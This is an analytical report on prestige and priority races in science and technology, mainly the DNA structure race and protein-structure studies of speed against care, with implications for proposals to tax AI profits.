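# Technology races run for prestige and priority, and what they suggest about AI

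## What makes a technology race one for prestige or priority?

A technology race is a contest in which rivals pursue the same technical goal and each sets its pace by what the others do or might do. Companies race to patent drugs, and states race to build weapons. In a smaller group of races, the main reward for at least some participants was credit or national standing. Biologists, for example, raced to work out the structure of DNA in the early 1950s, a company and a public consortium raced to sequence the human genome at the end of the 1990s, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced into space.

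These old contests bear on current proposals to slow the development of AI by taxing or capping what developers earn from it. The proposals assume that developers race because the winner expects to get rich. *Reducing profit motivations in AI development*, a forum post from about the spring of 2023, puts profit motives at the core of the race and floats taxes of 80% or more on AI profits. Its author concedes that researchers might still chase risky breakthroughs for high-profile publications, but suspects that this pressure would be considerably weaker. The post gives no evidence for that suspicion, but past races offer some evidence on the question.

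Recent economic models of AI competition mostly assume that developers race for profit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when "profit-maximizing firms" would slow down without government intervention, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each AI company weighs the danger of a catastrophe against two benefits of speed, earlier income and better odds of winning a commercial prize. Being first has no value of its own in this model. With three companies racing, the most dangerous stretch of development takes 18 months, but it would take 55 months if speed no longer helped to win the prize. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race as fast as the scenario requires. Any desire for glory that drives real developers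 would therefore appear in the model as commercial ambition, and a reader could easily overestimate the effect of a change in profits.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity by putting a price on it, to redistribute gains and costs, and to pay for regulators. Developers' motives for racing matter a great deal to the first purpose, because it is the only one that requires them to change their behaviour. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, which would levy a one-time tax in company stock to start a public wealth fund, could redistribute gains whatever the companies' motives.

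Even developers who care only about money might not slow down. One proposed remedy for the pressure to deploy unsafe systems is a windfall clause, under which developers commit to donating a significant share of any extremely large profits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack used a model to explore how to design a clause that firms would have reason to join. But Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact. Taking resources away can also backfire. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), summarizing a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, reports that when few firms compete, giving them more resources may improve safety because they can then be both fast and careful.

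### Priority

Priority is recognition for being the first to make a discovery or achieve a feat. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of why scientists want it so much. In 1957 he argued that the only property right a scientist has in a discovery is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in producing it (quoted in Hill and Stein, 2025, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*). A result counts only once its discoverer has made it public, and from then on anyone may use it. Merton made this common ownership one of the four norms of science, along with universalism, disinterestedness and organized scepticism (*The reward system of science*). Scientists can still get credit for a result they have given away, but by custom it goes to whoever published first.

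Economists reach much the same conclusion by looking at incentives. Basic research seldom yields anything to sell, and it is hard to stop others from using its findings, so credit has to provide some of the incentive that profit provides elsewhere. Hill and Stein contrast patent races, in which inventors compete for profits, with priority races, in which researchers compete for journal placement, citations and the regard of their peers. The two can look alike from outside because both reward speed and get people to disclose what they have found, and losing hurts in both. Scientists say they have been "scooped" when a rival publishes first on the same problem, and Hill and Stein estimate that in one field of biology, scooped papers receive 21% fewer citations.

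Money plays some part in races for priority. *The reward system of science* describes recognition as both symbolic and material. A famous first result can bring a professorship, a larger laboratory or a cash prize. These rewards come from universities, funders and academies, so a tax on company profits would not affect them.

Scientists competed for priority long before science became crowded and well funded. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, for example, fought over who had invented calculus. When James Watson, one of the two scientists who won the race to find the structure of DNA, published a memoir about it in 1968, some readers took its account of scheming and hurry as the mark of a new kind of scientist. Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, called this a mythology. Because the desire for priority has survived many changes in how research is funded, it is unlikely to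 disappear when one source of funding does, although scientists might then do less research, and do it more slowly.

### Prestige

In *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, Barnhart (2022) defines prestige as a belief about other people's beliefs. A state has prestige when everyone thinks that everyone else credits it with some admired quality, such as technical skill, even if it lacks that quality. Prestige is also relative, because a trait that many states share impresses nobody, so one state's gain tends to be another's loss. According to Barnhart, states seek prestige because citizens and leaders enjoy belonging to an admired nation, and because admired nations have more influence, which can later bring material benefits.

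Barnhart writes about states, but a company or a laboratory can hold prestige in the same sense. Prestige differs from priority mainly in its audience. The first team to solve the shape of an obscure protein gets priority from the few hundred specialists who can judge the work, but probably no prestige beyond them. A state can gain prestige without being first at anything, by owning the largest navy or the widest empire. Being first with a spectacular new technology brings both priority and prestige, and Barnhart notes that the runner-up gets little.

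Political scientists had mostly studied races between states as security races, in which each side arms to protect itself from the other. Barnhart identifies four differences between security races and prestige races.

| | Security race | Prestige race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | Repair a military or strategic weakness | Shape the world's belief about who leads |
| Investments | Whatever best counters the rival's strength | Exclusive, conspicuous feats that a wide public understands |
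| Trigger | A rival's military or technological investment | A prestigious achievement by a state of slightly lower rank, in a field on which the leader's standing rests |
| Competitors | Military or historical rivals | States close to each other in rank |

The investments are the easiest of these to observe. A country gains no prestige from an achievement that is secret or that only engineers can appreciate, though a secret weapon can still protect it. Barnhart cites a fifteenth-century competition to build the most powerful wide-mouthed cannon, which ended in guns too large to move with an army. If racers spend on what the public can see, we would expect them to economize on what it cannot, such as testing and scientific instruments. This inference from the theory can be tested against the history of space flight.

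Prestige races may also differ in timing, starting late and then running very fast. A state that feels threatened responds quickly, to keep the period of weakness short. A state that already leads in prestige has good reason to leave things as they are, because spectacular projects cost a lot and may do little for its strength. It tends to hold back until a challenger's feat puts its rank in doubt, and then, on Barnhart's account, to spend too much. Britain had little wish to compete for African colonies in the 1870s and 1880s, and joined in wholeheartedly only after France had nearly doubled its holdings there between 1890 and 1894.

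Barnhart accepts that security and prestige often drive the same project, and suggests judging the share of each by what states buy. By this test, prestige plays a larger part when an investment has less immediate military use and draws more attention. The test works well for a giant cannon but badly for a nuclear arsenal, which both frightens and impresses other states.

### Three races and a further test

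The race for the structure of DNA ran from about 1951 to 1953. James Watson and Francis Crick worked at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins at King's College London, and the chemist Linus Pauling at the California Institute of Technology. The Medical Research Council, a British public funder, supported both British laboratories. Watson and Crick won, publishing their double helix in April 1953. This is the clearest priority race of the three because nobody could expect to own the molecule's structure, though curiosity and career concerns motivated the scientists as well as credit.

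The Human Genome Project, a public consortium, set out in 1990 to read the full sequence of human DNA. The American government paid for most of the American work, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, paid for much of the British work. In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and an instrument manufacturer founded Celera Genomics to do the job faster. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, officially as a tie, and the public project declared its sequence complete in 2003. Celera had investors and planned to sell access to its data, so profit was one of its motives, but scientists on both sides also wanted the credit.

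The space race began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit, and reached its climax in July 1969, when the American Apollo programme landed two men on the Moon. Taxpayers paid for it, and Barnhart reports that the United States spent over 4% of its federal budget on it at the peak. The Soviet Union led early on and launched the first human into space in 1961, but most people remember the American Moon landing. Barnhart treats the space race as the model of a prestige race, but it also had a military side. The rockets were closely related to nuclear missiles, and the American government had spy satellites in mind from the start.

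Supersonic airliners are another test case. In the 1960s, Britain and France together, the Soviet Union, and the United States each set out to build a passenger aircraft that flew faster than sound. Governments funded the work, although the aircraft were supposed to earn money. The United States dropped out after Congress cut off funding in 1971.

### What the comparison can and cannot settle

These cases are worth comparing on three points: how much the rivalry sped up the work, whether the racers cut corners, and how they responded to financial levers. Cutting corners means dropping checks, tests, quality or fair dealing to finish sooner. Financial levers are changes in money that were meant to alter the race or could have altered it, such as taxes, budgets, grants, share prices and the prospect of patents.

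Money can be both the reward for winning a technology race and the means of running in it, and the debate about AI tends to conflate the two. A tax on profits reduces the reward, while a budget cut takes away the means. For example, a profits tax would not affect a space agency that earns no profit, but the agency cannot fly without its appropriation. So if a race for prestige slows after a budget cut, that is little evidence of what a tax on winnings would do, unless the tax also makes investors unwilling to fund the work.

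The choice of cases limits any conclusion, because people remember races with a close finish and a great prize, and forget rivals who gave up early or never knew they had competition. Hill and Stein explain that scooped teams often abandon their projects, which then leave no trace in the published record. They could study the losers only because structural biologists, who map the shapes of large molecules such as proteins, must deposit their results in a shared database before they publish. Among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, they found 1,611 races, involving about 5% of all projects, in which rival teams had each deposited the same structure before either result was public. Most of the losing teams were caught by surprise near the end. In the famous races the rivals knew about each other and reacted, so those races are more useful for thinking about strategy but less typical of science.

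Barnhart faces the same difficulty and argues that the space race is representative, partly because its features follow from the nature of prestige and partly because the scramble for Africa shared many of them. The first argument is stronger. Barnhart chose the space race as an ideal case for studying prestige and examined only the American side, so the case can show how a strong prestige motive operates but not how often one occurs. In 2022, Barnhart remarked that AI breakthroughs were often hard for non-experts to see or understand, which is one of several reasons to doubt that AI fits the pattern.

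A harder problem is that nobody can rerun a project without the rival. Hill and Stein come close to a controlled comparison, since their paired teams had finished nearly identical work, but both teams had been in a race, so comparing the winner with the loser cannot show what would have happened without one. The genome and Moon projects have no such pair. The nearest substitute is to compare a timetable that one side published before its rival appeared with what that side did afterwards. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because large projects miss their dates, and occasionally beat them, for reasons unrelated to competition.

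## How does the reward for being first trade speed against care?

Charles Darwin disliked the custom of naming a species after whoever first described it, because it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, quote this complaint and test whether it holds for modern science. They built a model of scientists racing for credit, then checked its predictions against about 20,000 protein structures. Few fields allow such a test, because it is usually hard to separate the quality of scientists' work from the importance of the project.

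### When to stop working

In the model, two scientists work separately on the same project and get credit only when they publish. Each first decides how much to invest in getting the project started, which for a protein mostly means the effort of growing a usable crystal. Investing more makes the project more likely to get started, with diminishing returns. A scientist who gets started then chooses how many months to work before publishing. Each extra month improves the quality of the work, but by less than the month before. The value of the finished result is its potential (how much the field would value a perfect answer) multiplied by its quality, and whoever publishes first receives a larger share of that value than whoever publishes second. Neither scientist knows whether the other has started.

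Suppose first that there is no rival. Another month of work improves the result but postpones the reward. In the appendix to *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein show that the scientist should stop when

Q′(m) / Q(m) = r

where Q(m) is quality after m months, Q′(m) is the speed at which it is still rising, and r is the monthly rate at which the scientist marks down later rewards. With r at 2%, the scientist keeps going for as long as another month would improve the result by more than 2%.

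A possible rival gives the scientist a further reason to stop. The condition becomes

Q′(m) / Q(m) = r + g(W − L) / (Δ[2W − g(W − L)])

where g is the probability that the rival has started, W and L are the winner's and the loser's shares of the credit, and Δ is the largest number of months by which the two starting dates might differ. The added term is the fraction of the expected credit that one more month of work puts at risk. Scientists therefore publish while the result is still improving quite fast. They hurry most when a rival is likely, when the loser gets little, and when both probably started at about the same time. If second place paid as well as first, the added term would vanish and each would take as long as a scientist with no rival. A planner who cared only about the knowledge, and not about who produced it, would choose that same longer duration.

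The project's potential matters at the start, when scientists decide how much to spend on entering the race, but it appears in neither condition. A promising project attracts more spending, so a rival is more likely to be working on it, and everyone who enters has reason to hurry. The model therefore predicts that scientists will finish their most important projects fastest and do them with the least care.

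### A worked example

The following numbers are this report's own illustration and not estimates by Hill and Stein. Let quality after m months be 1 − e^(−bm), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. Let discounting and the risk of being scooped together shrink the reward at a constant rate a, and let the loser get nothing. A prize of size V is then worth

V × (1 − e^(−bm)) × e^(−am)

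to someone who publishes after m months. This is largest at m = (1/b) ln(1 + b/a), where quality is b/(a + b). With b = 0.10, the results are:

| Situation | Rate a, per month | Best time to publish | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rival | 0.02 | 17.9 months | 0.83 |
| Some risk of being scooped | 0.05 | 11.0 months | 0.67 |
| High risk of being scooped | 0.10 | 6.9 months | 0.50 |

A scientist who faces a high risk of being beaten by a rival spends 61% less time on the work than one with no rival, and the quality is 40% lower. Quality falls by less than time because the scientist cuts the last months of work, which add the least to quality.

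The best publication date doesn't depend on the size of the prize, V, because doubling or halving V multiplies the payoff of every possible date by the same number. The size of the prize affects who enters the race, and it affects an entrant's pace only by changing the number of rivals. Halving the prize would therefore slow nobody down if every rival still entered.

The result depends on the assumption that care takes nothing but time. If each month of work also costs money, a smaller prize makes the last improvements less worth paying for, so entrants publish sooner and with lower quality. Cutting the prize would then do harm unless it also drove rivals away.

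### Evidence from protein structures

The Protein Data Bank, a database shared by structural biologists, scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into an index of quality. The first measures how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, the second measures how well the proposed structure fits the tenth of the data that the scientist set aside while building it, and the third measures how much of the protein's backbone bends at implausible angles. The data bank calculates or checks the scores itself, so scientists cannot inflate their own.

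Hill and Stein measured each structure's potential by predicting how highly it would rank for citations in its first three years. They used only what a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction accounts for only about 18% of the variation in rank, but scientists also have to guess at a project's potential when they choose it.

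Hill and Stein then compared projects near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) with projects near the bottom (the 10th). The high-potential projects were about 60% more likely to end in a race between two teams, though the chance was still about one in ten. Low-potential projects typically took 1.8 years from the collection of X-ray data, and high-potential projects took about two and a half months less. The high-potential projects were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which is roughly the distance from the middle of a ranking to the bottom quarter. A preference for glamorous proteins among careless scientists could explain only part of this gap. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same person, a quality gap of about half a standard deviation remained, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

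A more serious worry is that important proteins might be harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts difficulty, shrank the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also made a comparison with publicly funded structural-genomics groups, which since the early 2000s have solved proteins to fill gaps in the map of known structures. These groups presumably care less about priority, because they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, while other scientists publish on more than four-fifths. If difficulty explained the gap, the quality of these groups' work would fall just as steeply as potential rises.

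The quality of structural-genomics groups' work also falls as a protein's potential rises, but less steeply than that of other scientists. The two do work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, and the gap widens as potential increases. Hill and Stein attribute this gap to competition, which they estimate lowers the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations and speeds them up by more than four months. They consider the 0.4 conservative because the structural-genomics groups may also compete a little.

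The same comparison gives reason not to equate haste with low quality. On average, the structural-genomics groups deposited their structures more than a year sooner than other scientists, and the structures were somewhat better. This is partly because they worked on smaller molecules and often did not write a paper. The data bank's dates also leave out the months spent growing crystals, when rushing can do much of the damage. The results on quality are therefore more reliable than the results on time.

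Hill and Stein tested the link more directly in a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and varied its details at random. Scientists who read that the work would probably appear in a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, against 57% for those who read that it would probably appear in a middling one. In a separate question, scientists who were fairly sure they had no rival expected to take 17 months to finish, compared with 11 months for those who were fairly sure they had one.

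These durations are close to those in the first two rows of the worked example, but quality falls by a fifth in the example, whereas the scientists with a rival planned only 3.4% fewer checks, on a score covering six kinds. The drops were larger, at 5% to 10%, for repeating key experiments and running extra ones. The two measures differ, since a scientist can carry out every check on the list and still do each one hastily. Scientists may also be reluctant to admit in a survey that they would skip checks. Hill and Stein put the same questions to researchers in other fields, from ecology to optics, and got 8,237 complete answers. Competition shortened the expected work in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all of them.

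### What haste costs

By one rule of thumb, a structure must meet minimum standards for detail and fit to be good enough for designing drugs. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss the standard for detail, and about 45% miss the one for fit.

Hill and Stein found that later work recovers about 75% of the quality lost to racing, based on replacing each first structure with the best version deposited since. Better equipment probably accounts for some of that recovery. The recovery is also slow, since the first improvement takes an average of 3.1 years to appear and the best version takes 4.1 years.

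Racing is also expensive, because a second team can seldom build on the first team's crystal. Hill and Stein give the example of a scientist who could produce a good structure in a year but rushes out a poorer one in six months. Anyone who wants the good structure must then start almost from scratch and work on it for a full year, so the field spends eighteen months instead of twelve. They put the cost of a typical structure at $120,000 and estimate that racing has cost about $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. With other assumptions about the cost per structure, the range widens to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The middle of the range is about what the Human Genome Project cost.

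The upper figures are hard to believe because they count all 54,816 repeated structures, including repeats that improved nothing. The lower ones count only the 18,963 that met Hill and Stein's strictest test of improvement, and scientists would probably have made some of those anyway. The cost of racing may well be closer to $2 billion than to $6 billion. Even $2 billion is about twice what the United States spent on its main structural-genomics programme. Hill and Stein did not measure how much harder scientists work because they hope for credit, so they do not conclude that science needs less competition.

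### What scientists lose and what they fear

How much scientists should hurry depends on how much they lose by coming second. In *Scooped!*, a study of 1,611 races in the same database, Hill and Stein found that the losing paper gets 21% fewer citations than the winner, which leaves it with 44% of the pair's total. Economists have often assumed that the winner takes everything. Scooped projects were only 2.6% less likely to be published, though they were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Most of the citation penalty comes from editors' decisions, since the difference in citations fell to 4% once Hill and Stein accounted for the journal.

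The penalty for losing also depends on how well known each laboratory is. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received 46%, less than the loser. Being well known may therefore bring more recognition than narrowly finishing first.

Scientists overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the damage it does. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it at 27%, when it was about 3%. The biologists expected a scooped paper to lose 59% of its citations, nearly three times the real penalty, and gave it a 67% chance of publication, when the real rate was 85%.

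In the bottom row of the worked example, a rival is certain to be in the race and may have started up to 12.5 months earlier or later, and the loser gets nothing. The best time to publish is then 6.9 months. If the loser instead faces the penalty that scientists fear, the best time is 10.5 months, with a quality of 0.65. With the penalty that Hill and Stein measured, it is 14.8 months, with a quality of 0.77. Mistaken beliefs about the penalty would thus cut more than four months of useful work, even if scientists judged the likelihood of rivals correctly.

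Scientists have more at stake than citations to one paper. In the five years after a race, scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their other work than the scientists who beat them, and for novices the gap was 34%. Winners came somewhat more often from top universities, so being scooped may not have caused the whole gap. Still, a young researcher who fears being scooped may be judging the danger to their career sensibly, even if they overestimate the damage to the paper.

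Losing a race early enough can also lead to more thorough work. Teams that learned of a rival's publication after collecting their data, but before depositing a protein structure, took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams scooped at the last moment. They tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does. Because they could no longer be first, they had more reason to offer something the winner had not.

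### An experiment on an AI race

Structural biologists mostly race against rivals they cannot see. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a race for money in which each side could watch the other. They paired people recruited online and asked each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more that round. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

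The player in front at the end won £2, and players who tied split it. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers did not face this risk. Everyone received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more.

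The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. From the second round on, they played Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Some Unsafe play makes sense even at 90%, because in a nine-round race a single Unsafe move is enough to beat an opponent who always plays Safe, and it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. But a player who chose Unsafe 56% of the time and won would have had about a 50% chance of losing everything.

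The main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% played no more safely than people facing 60%, and a taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, did not predict who would play Unsafe. The researchers added a 10% group later, after seeing how people behaved. Their theoretical analysis of a few simple strategies gives players reason to open with an Unsafe move at 10% and 60%, but a Safe one at 90%. Actual behaviour instead changed between 10% and 60% and stayed the same between 60% and 90%.

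The clearest other pattern was that players imitated their opponents. The odds of an Unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just played Unsafe as when the opponent had just played Safe.

The evidence for the claim in the title is much weaker. In the simplest analysis that included race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. Players who were behind were more likely to play Unsafe only in a more complicated analysis, and mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. This result was borderline (p = 0.048, or 0.113 without adjusting for the player's first move). After playing Unsafe themselves, players who were behind were less likely to play it again than players who were ahead.

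So the experiment does not establish that falling behind mattered more than the level of risk. The opponent's last move was a better predictor than either, but some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, which would look like imitation. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for such differences, the effect of the opponent's last move shrank by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance. They warn that none of these patterns proves that one player's move caused the other's.

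### From laboratories to large engineering projects

Hill and Stein say their results should hold in other fields if researchers agree in advance on which projects matter most, second place is worth much less than first, and quality comes from steady effort rather than lucky breakthroughs. The races to land on the Moon and to sequence the human genome clearly met the first two conditions. Much of engineering meets the third, because reliability comes largely from testing, which takes time. The basic trade-off between speed and care should therefore apply in such fields, though its size may differ from what was measured for proteins.

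Rivals in a large project can usually follow some of each other's progress, so one side can slow down when the other has trouble and speed up when the other succeeds. Hill and Stein's model leaves out such reactions. The AI race experiment includes them, but its players were strangers who risked a few pounds over about nine rounds. They had no regulators and no engineers to object to a launch date, and a setback harmed only the player who took the risk. The experiment gives some reason to look for imitation between rivals in real projects, but little basis for estimating how strong it would be.

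Money also has more effect in a large engineering project than in Hill and Stein's model, where spending helps a scientist get started but quality then depends only on time. An engineering project can hire more people and run tests in parallel, which in the worked example would raise b, the speed at which quality improves. With a at 0.10, doubling b from 0.10 to 0.20 shortens the best finishing time from 6.9 months to 5.5 and raises quality from 0.50 to 0.67. A well-funded race can therefore be both faster and more careful than a poorly funded one, much as Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn concluded about AI companies with few competitors. So cutting the funds of a project that is still racing may make it slower and less careful.

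A team can win full credit for a mediocre protein structure, but none for a rocket that explodes on the launch pad. Engineers in a race therefore have a strong reason to maintain the quality a successful demonstration requires, but less reason to protect safety margins that will probably go unused or features that matter only after the prize has been won. In engineering races, average quality may be a poor measure of corner-cutting, and accident rates or missing tests may be better ones.

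The harm done by haste depends mainly on whether someone can repair the work later. Hill and Stein contrast protein structures with a survey of egg proteins from hundreds of bird species. If the ornithologist had published early with half the species, others could have added the rest without repeating anything. A clinical trial is more like a protein structure, because fixing a flaw can mean redoing the work. In 2020, some volunteers in AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial received half doses by mistake, probably because of the extreme time pressure, and correcting the error would have meant starting again with new volunteers. Engineers can redesign a spacecraft or an airliner after a fatal accident, but they cannot undo the deaths, so the 75% recovery in protein quality does not show how much harm haste does there.

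## How did the race for the structure of DNA reward haste?

By 1951 chemists knew the parts of a DNA molecule. Alternating sugar and phosphate groups form the backbone of a chain, and each sugar carries one of four bases: adenine, thymine, guanine or cytosine. Nobody knew how many chains a molecule contained, how they held together, or whether the bases pointed inwards or outwards. Evidence was growing that genes consist of DNA, so its structure might show how genes are copied.

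At King's College London, Franklin and Wilkins sent X-rays through fibres of DNA and measured the pattern the scattered rays left on film. The pattern gives the distances at which a structure repeats, but does not directly show where the atoms are. In Cambridge, Watson and Crick instead built scale models to see which ones obeyed the rules of chemistry. Pauling, in California, had used this method to beat their laboratory to the alpha helix, a coil that occurs in many proteins. Model-building can be very quick, but it needs some reliable measurements to rule out wrong models, and Watson and Crick had none of their own.

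### The first model and Bragg's order

In November 1951 Watson went to London to hear Franklin present her results. He took no notes, and when Crick questioned him on a train the next morning he could not say reliably how much water her samples contained. They started building a model anyway. Watson recalls in *The Double Helix* (1968) that new parts might have taken a week to make, so he turned model carbon atoms into phosphorus atoms by adding bits of copper wire. Within two days he and Crick had a model of three chains, with the backbones in the middle and magnesium ions holding them together, and they telephoned Wilkins.

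The King's scientists came to see it the next morning. Franklin objected that water would surround the magnesium ions and keep them from gripping the phosphates. It also became clear that Watson had misremembered the water figure, and DNA held at least ten times as much water as the model. Sir Lawrence Bragg, who ran the Cavendish Laboratory, then told Watson and Crick to leave DNA to King's. By Watson's account, Bragg was tired of Crick, who had a thesis to finish, and it made little sense for Cambridge to duplicate the heavy investment at King's. Live Science's *'Lost' Letters Reveal Twists in Discovery of Double Helix* says instead that the pair had merely used their rivals' data. Crick did not seem very sorry. In a letter to Wilkins that December, which Discover's *Long-Lost Letters From DNA Pioneers Reveal Conflicts and Tensions* quotes, he hoped that "our burglary will at least produce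 a united front" at King's.

The order kept Watson and Crick from serious work on DNA for about fourteen months, though they still thought about it and sometimes fiddled with models after lunch in late 1952. They had offered King's the moulds for making model parts, but nobody there used them. So the order held back one team without speeding up the other, in which Franklin and Wilkins barely cooperated. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *New twists in double helix discovery story are uncovered*, their superior, John Randall, had promised Franklin sole charge of the DNA work without telling Wilkins, who expected to be her partner.

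The order probably delayed the discovery by much less than fourteen months, because Watson and Crick were stuck when it came and learned a good deal while it was in force. In mid-1952 they took in the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's finding that DNA contains about as much adenine as thymine, and about as much guanine as cytosine. Later that year the crystallographer Jerry Donohue, an expert on hydrogen bonds, moved into their office. Watson and Crick needed both men's help to get the structure right.

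### Pauling's triple helix

Pauling joined the race late and moved fast. He made his first calculations on 26 November 1952, told a colleague a week later that he had the structure, and sent off a paper with Robert Corey on 31 December (Hager, 1995, *The Triple Helix*). Their model, too, had three chains with the backbones in the middle, but it relied on hydrogen bonds between the phosphate groups to hold the chains together.

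A hydrogen bond needs a hydrogen atom, and the phosphates in DNA do not normally have one. DNA is an acid, so in a living cell its phosphates give up their hydrogen and become negatively charged. Negative charges crowded together in the middle of a molecule would push the chains apart. Positive ions such as sodium could cancel the charges, but Pauling had packed the core too tightly to fit them. Watson and Crick confirmed the basic chemistry in a textbook that Pauling had written. Franklin independently found several errors, which she listed in her *Notes on Pauling and Corey's "Proposed Structure for Nucleic Acids"*. She wrote to Pauling but did not change his mind.

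Hager calls Pauling's DNA paper a rush job. For the alpha helix, Pauling's laboratory had first measured the building blocks of proteins to a hundredth of an ångström (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), and he had waited two years between the rough idea and publication. For DNA he had no precise measurements of the building blocks, built no three-dimensional model, and did not have Corey check the figures a final time. Mirsky notes in *Double take* that he had only a few blurry X-ray images from the 1930s and one from 1947. When someone asked where the sodium ions would go, Pauling assumed the problem would sort itself out.

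In Hager's view, Pauling hurried because whoever first published a roughly correct structure would get the credit. Pauling later denied racing Watson and Crick. He may well have paid them little attention, but he knew that Wilkins and Franklin were working on DNA and that Bragg's laboratory had tried it.

Haste was probably not the only cause of the mistake. Pauling had earlier delayed publishing the alpha helix because one X-ray measurement contradicted it, and the measurement turned out not to matter. Hager thinks this taught him to trust his intuition over awkward evidence, which could have misled him even without a rival. Pauling also visited England in the summer of 1952 but did not go to King's to see the newer photographs.

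Pauling's gamble resembles the choice in Hill and Stein's model, where each extra month of checking puts some credit at risk. But a hasty result in their model still has some value, and Pauling's had almost none. His structure had the wrong number of chains and was inside out, so nobody could refine it into the right one.

### Six weeks in Cambridge

Pauling's manuscript reached Cambridge around the start of February 1953 through his son Peter, who shared an office with Watson and Crick. They had known since December that Pauling had a structure, and had feared the race was over. When they read the manuscript, they saw within minutes that its chemistry was wrong. They expected him to discover the mistake soon after publication, and thought they had up to six weeks before he was working full-time on DNA again.

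They exaggerated the danger, much like the biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed. Hager reports that Pauling had moved on to a theory of magnetism and, when he returned to DNA, tried to rescue his triple helix. The fear still led Watson to warn Bragg that Pauling must not get a second try while British scientists sat idle. Bragg, whom Pauling had beaten to several discoveries over twenty-five years, let Watson build models again. The Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, also attributes the permission to the Cavendish's wish not to lose to Pauling twice.

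Watson had brought Bragg new evidence. The day before, he had taken Pauling's manuscript to King's and quarrelled with Franklin, who insisted that nothing yet showed DNA to be a helix. Wilkins then showed him Photo 51, which Franklin's student Raymond Gosling had taken of DNA in its wet form. The spots in the photograph formed a black cross, the mark of a helix.

Watson first lost a day and a half on models with the backbones in the middle, although Franklin had argued that they belonged on the outside. After moving them outside, he had to fit bases of different sizes between them, and his first solution paired each base with another of the same kind. Pleased with this, he wrote to the biologist Max Delbrück about his beautiful new structure. Within about an hour of posting the letter, he learned from Donohue that the textbooks showed some hydrogen atoms of guanine and thymine in the wrong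 places, which meant the pairing would not work.

With the hydrogen atoms in the right places, adenine fits thymine and guanine fits cytosine, and the two pairs are the same size. This pairing explained Chargaff's figures. It also suggested how genes copy themselves, because the sequence of bases on one chain determines the sequence on the other. Watson described the structure to Delbrück on 12 March, about six weeks after Pauling's manuscript arrived.

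Publication was just as quick. Watson and Crick's paper, *A structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid* (1953), is dated 2 April, and *Nature* printed it on 25 April. In the interview *Going to Cambridge*, Watson explained that no referee read it, because Bragg's backing was enough for the editor.

### What the London measurements contributed

The X-ray evidence behind the double helix came from King's, and most of it from Franklin. Soon after arriving, she found that DNA takes two forms, a compact dry one (A) and an extended wet one (B), which earlier photographs had mixed together. The pattern of the B form showed that the helix completes a turn every 34 ångströms and that the flat bases lie 3.4 ångströms apart. Each turn therefore has ten bases, each rotated 36 degrees from the next. In Watson and Crick's model, angles between 30 and 40 degrees worked best. Pairing each base with its own kind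 would have required an angle of only 18 degrees, which gave Crick another reason to reject that scheme.

Wilkins had started earlier and had long expected a helix. Witkowski and Stillman (2026) recount in *James D. Watson (1928–2025)* that one of Wilkins's X-ray pictures first drew Watson to DNA.

Watson's own memoir gives some reason to doubt popular accounts, which often make Photo 51 the turning point. Crick and Wilkins already expected a helix, and Pauling had guessed one without seeing the photograph. The memoir's account of the B form as news to Watson in 1953 is also questionable. Physics Today's *Rosalind Franklin and the double helix* dates Franklin's first presentation of the two forms to a seminar at King's in November 1951, apparently the one that Watson attended without taking notes. The memoir is not always reliable. According to Witkowski and Stillman, Watson wrote it in the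 style of a novel, and Crick and Wilkins threatened to sue if Harvard published it.

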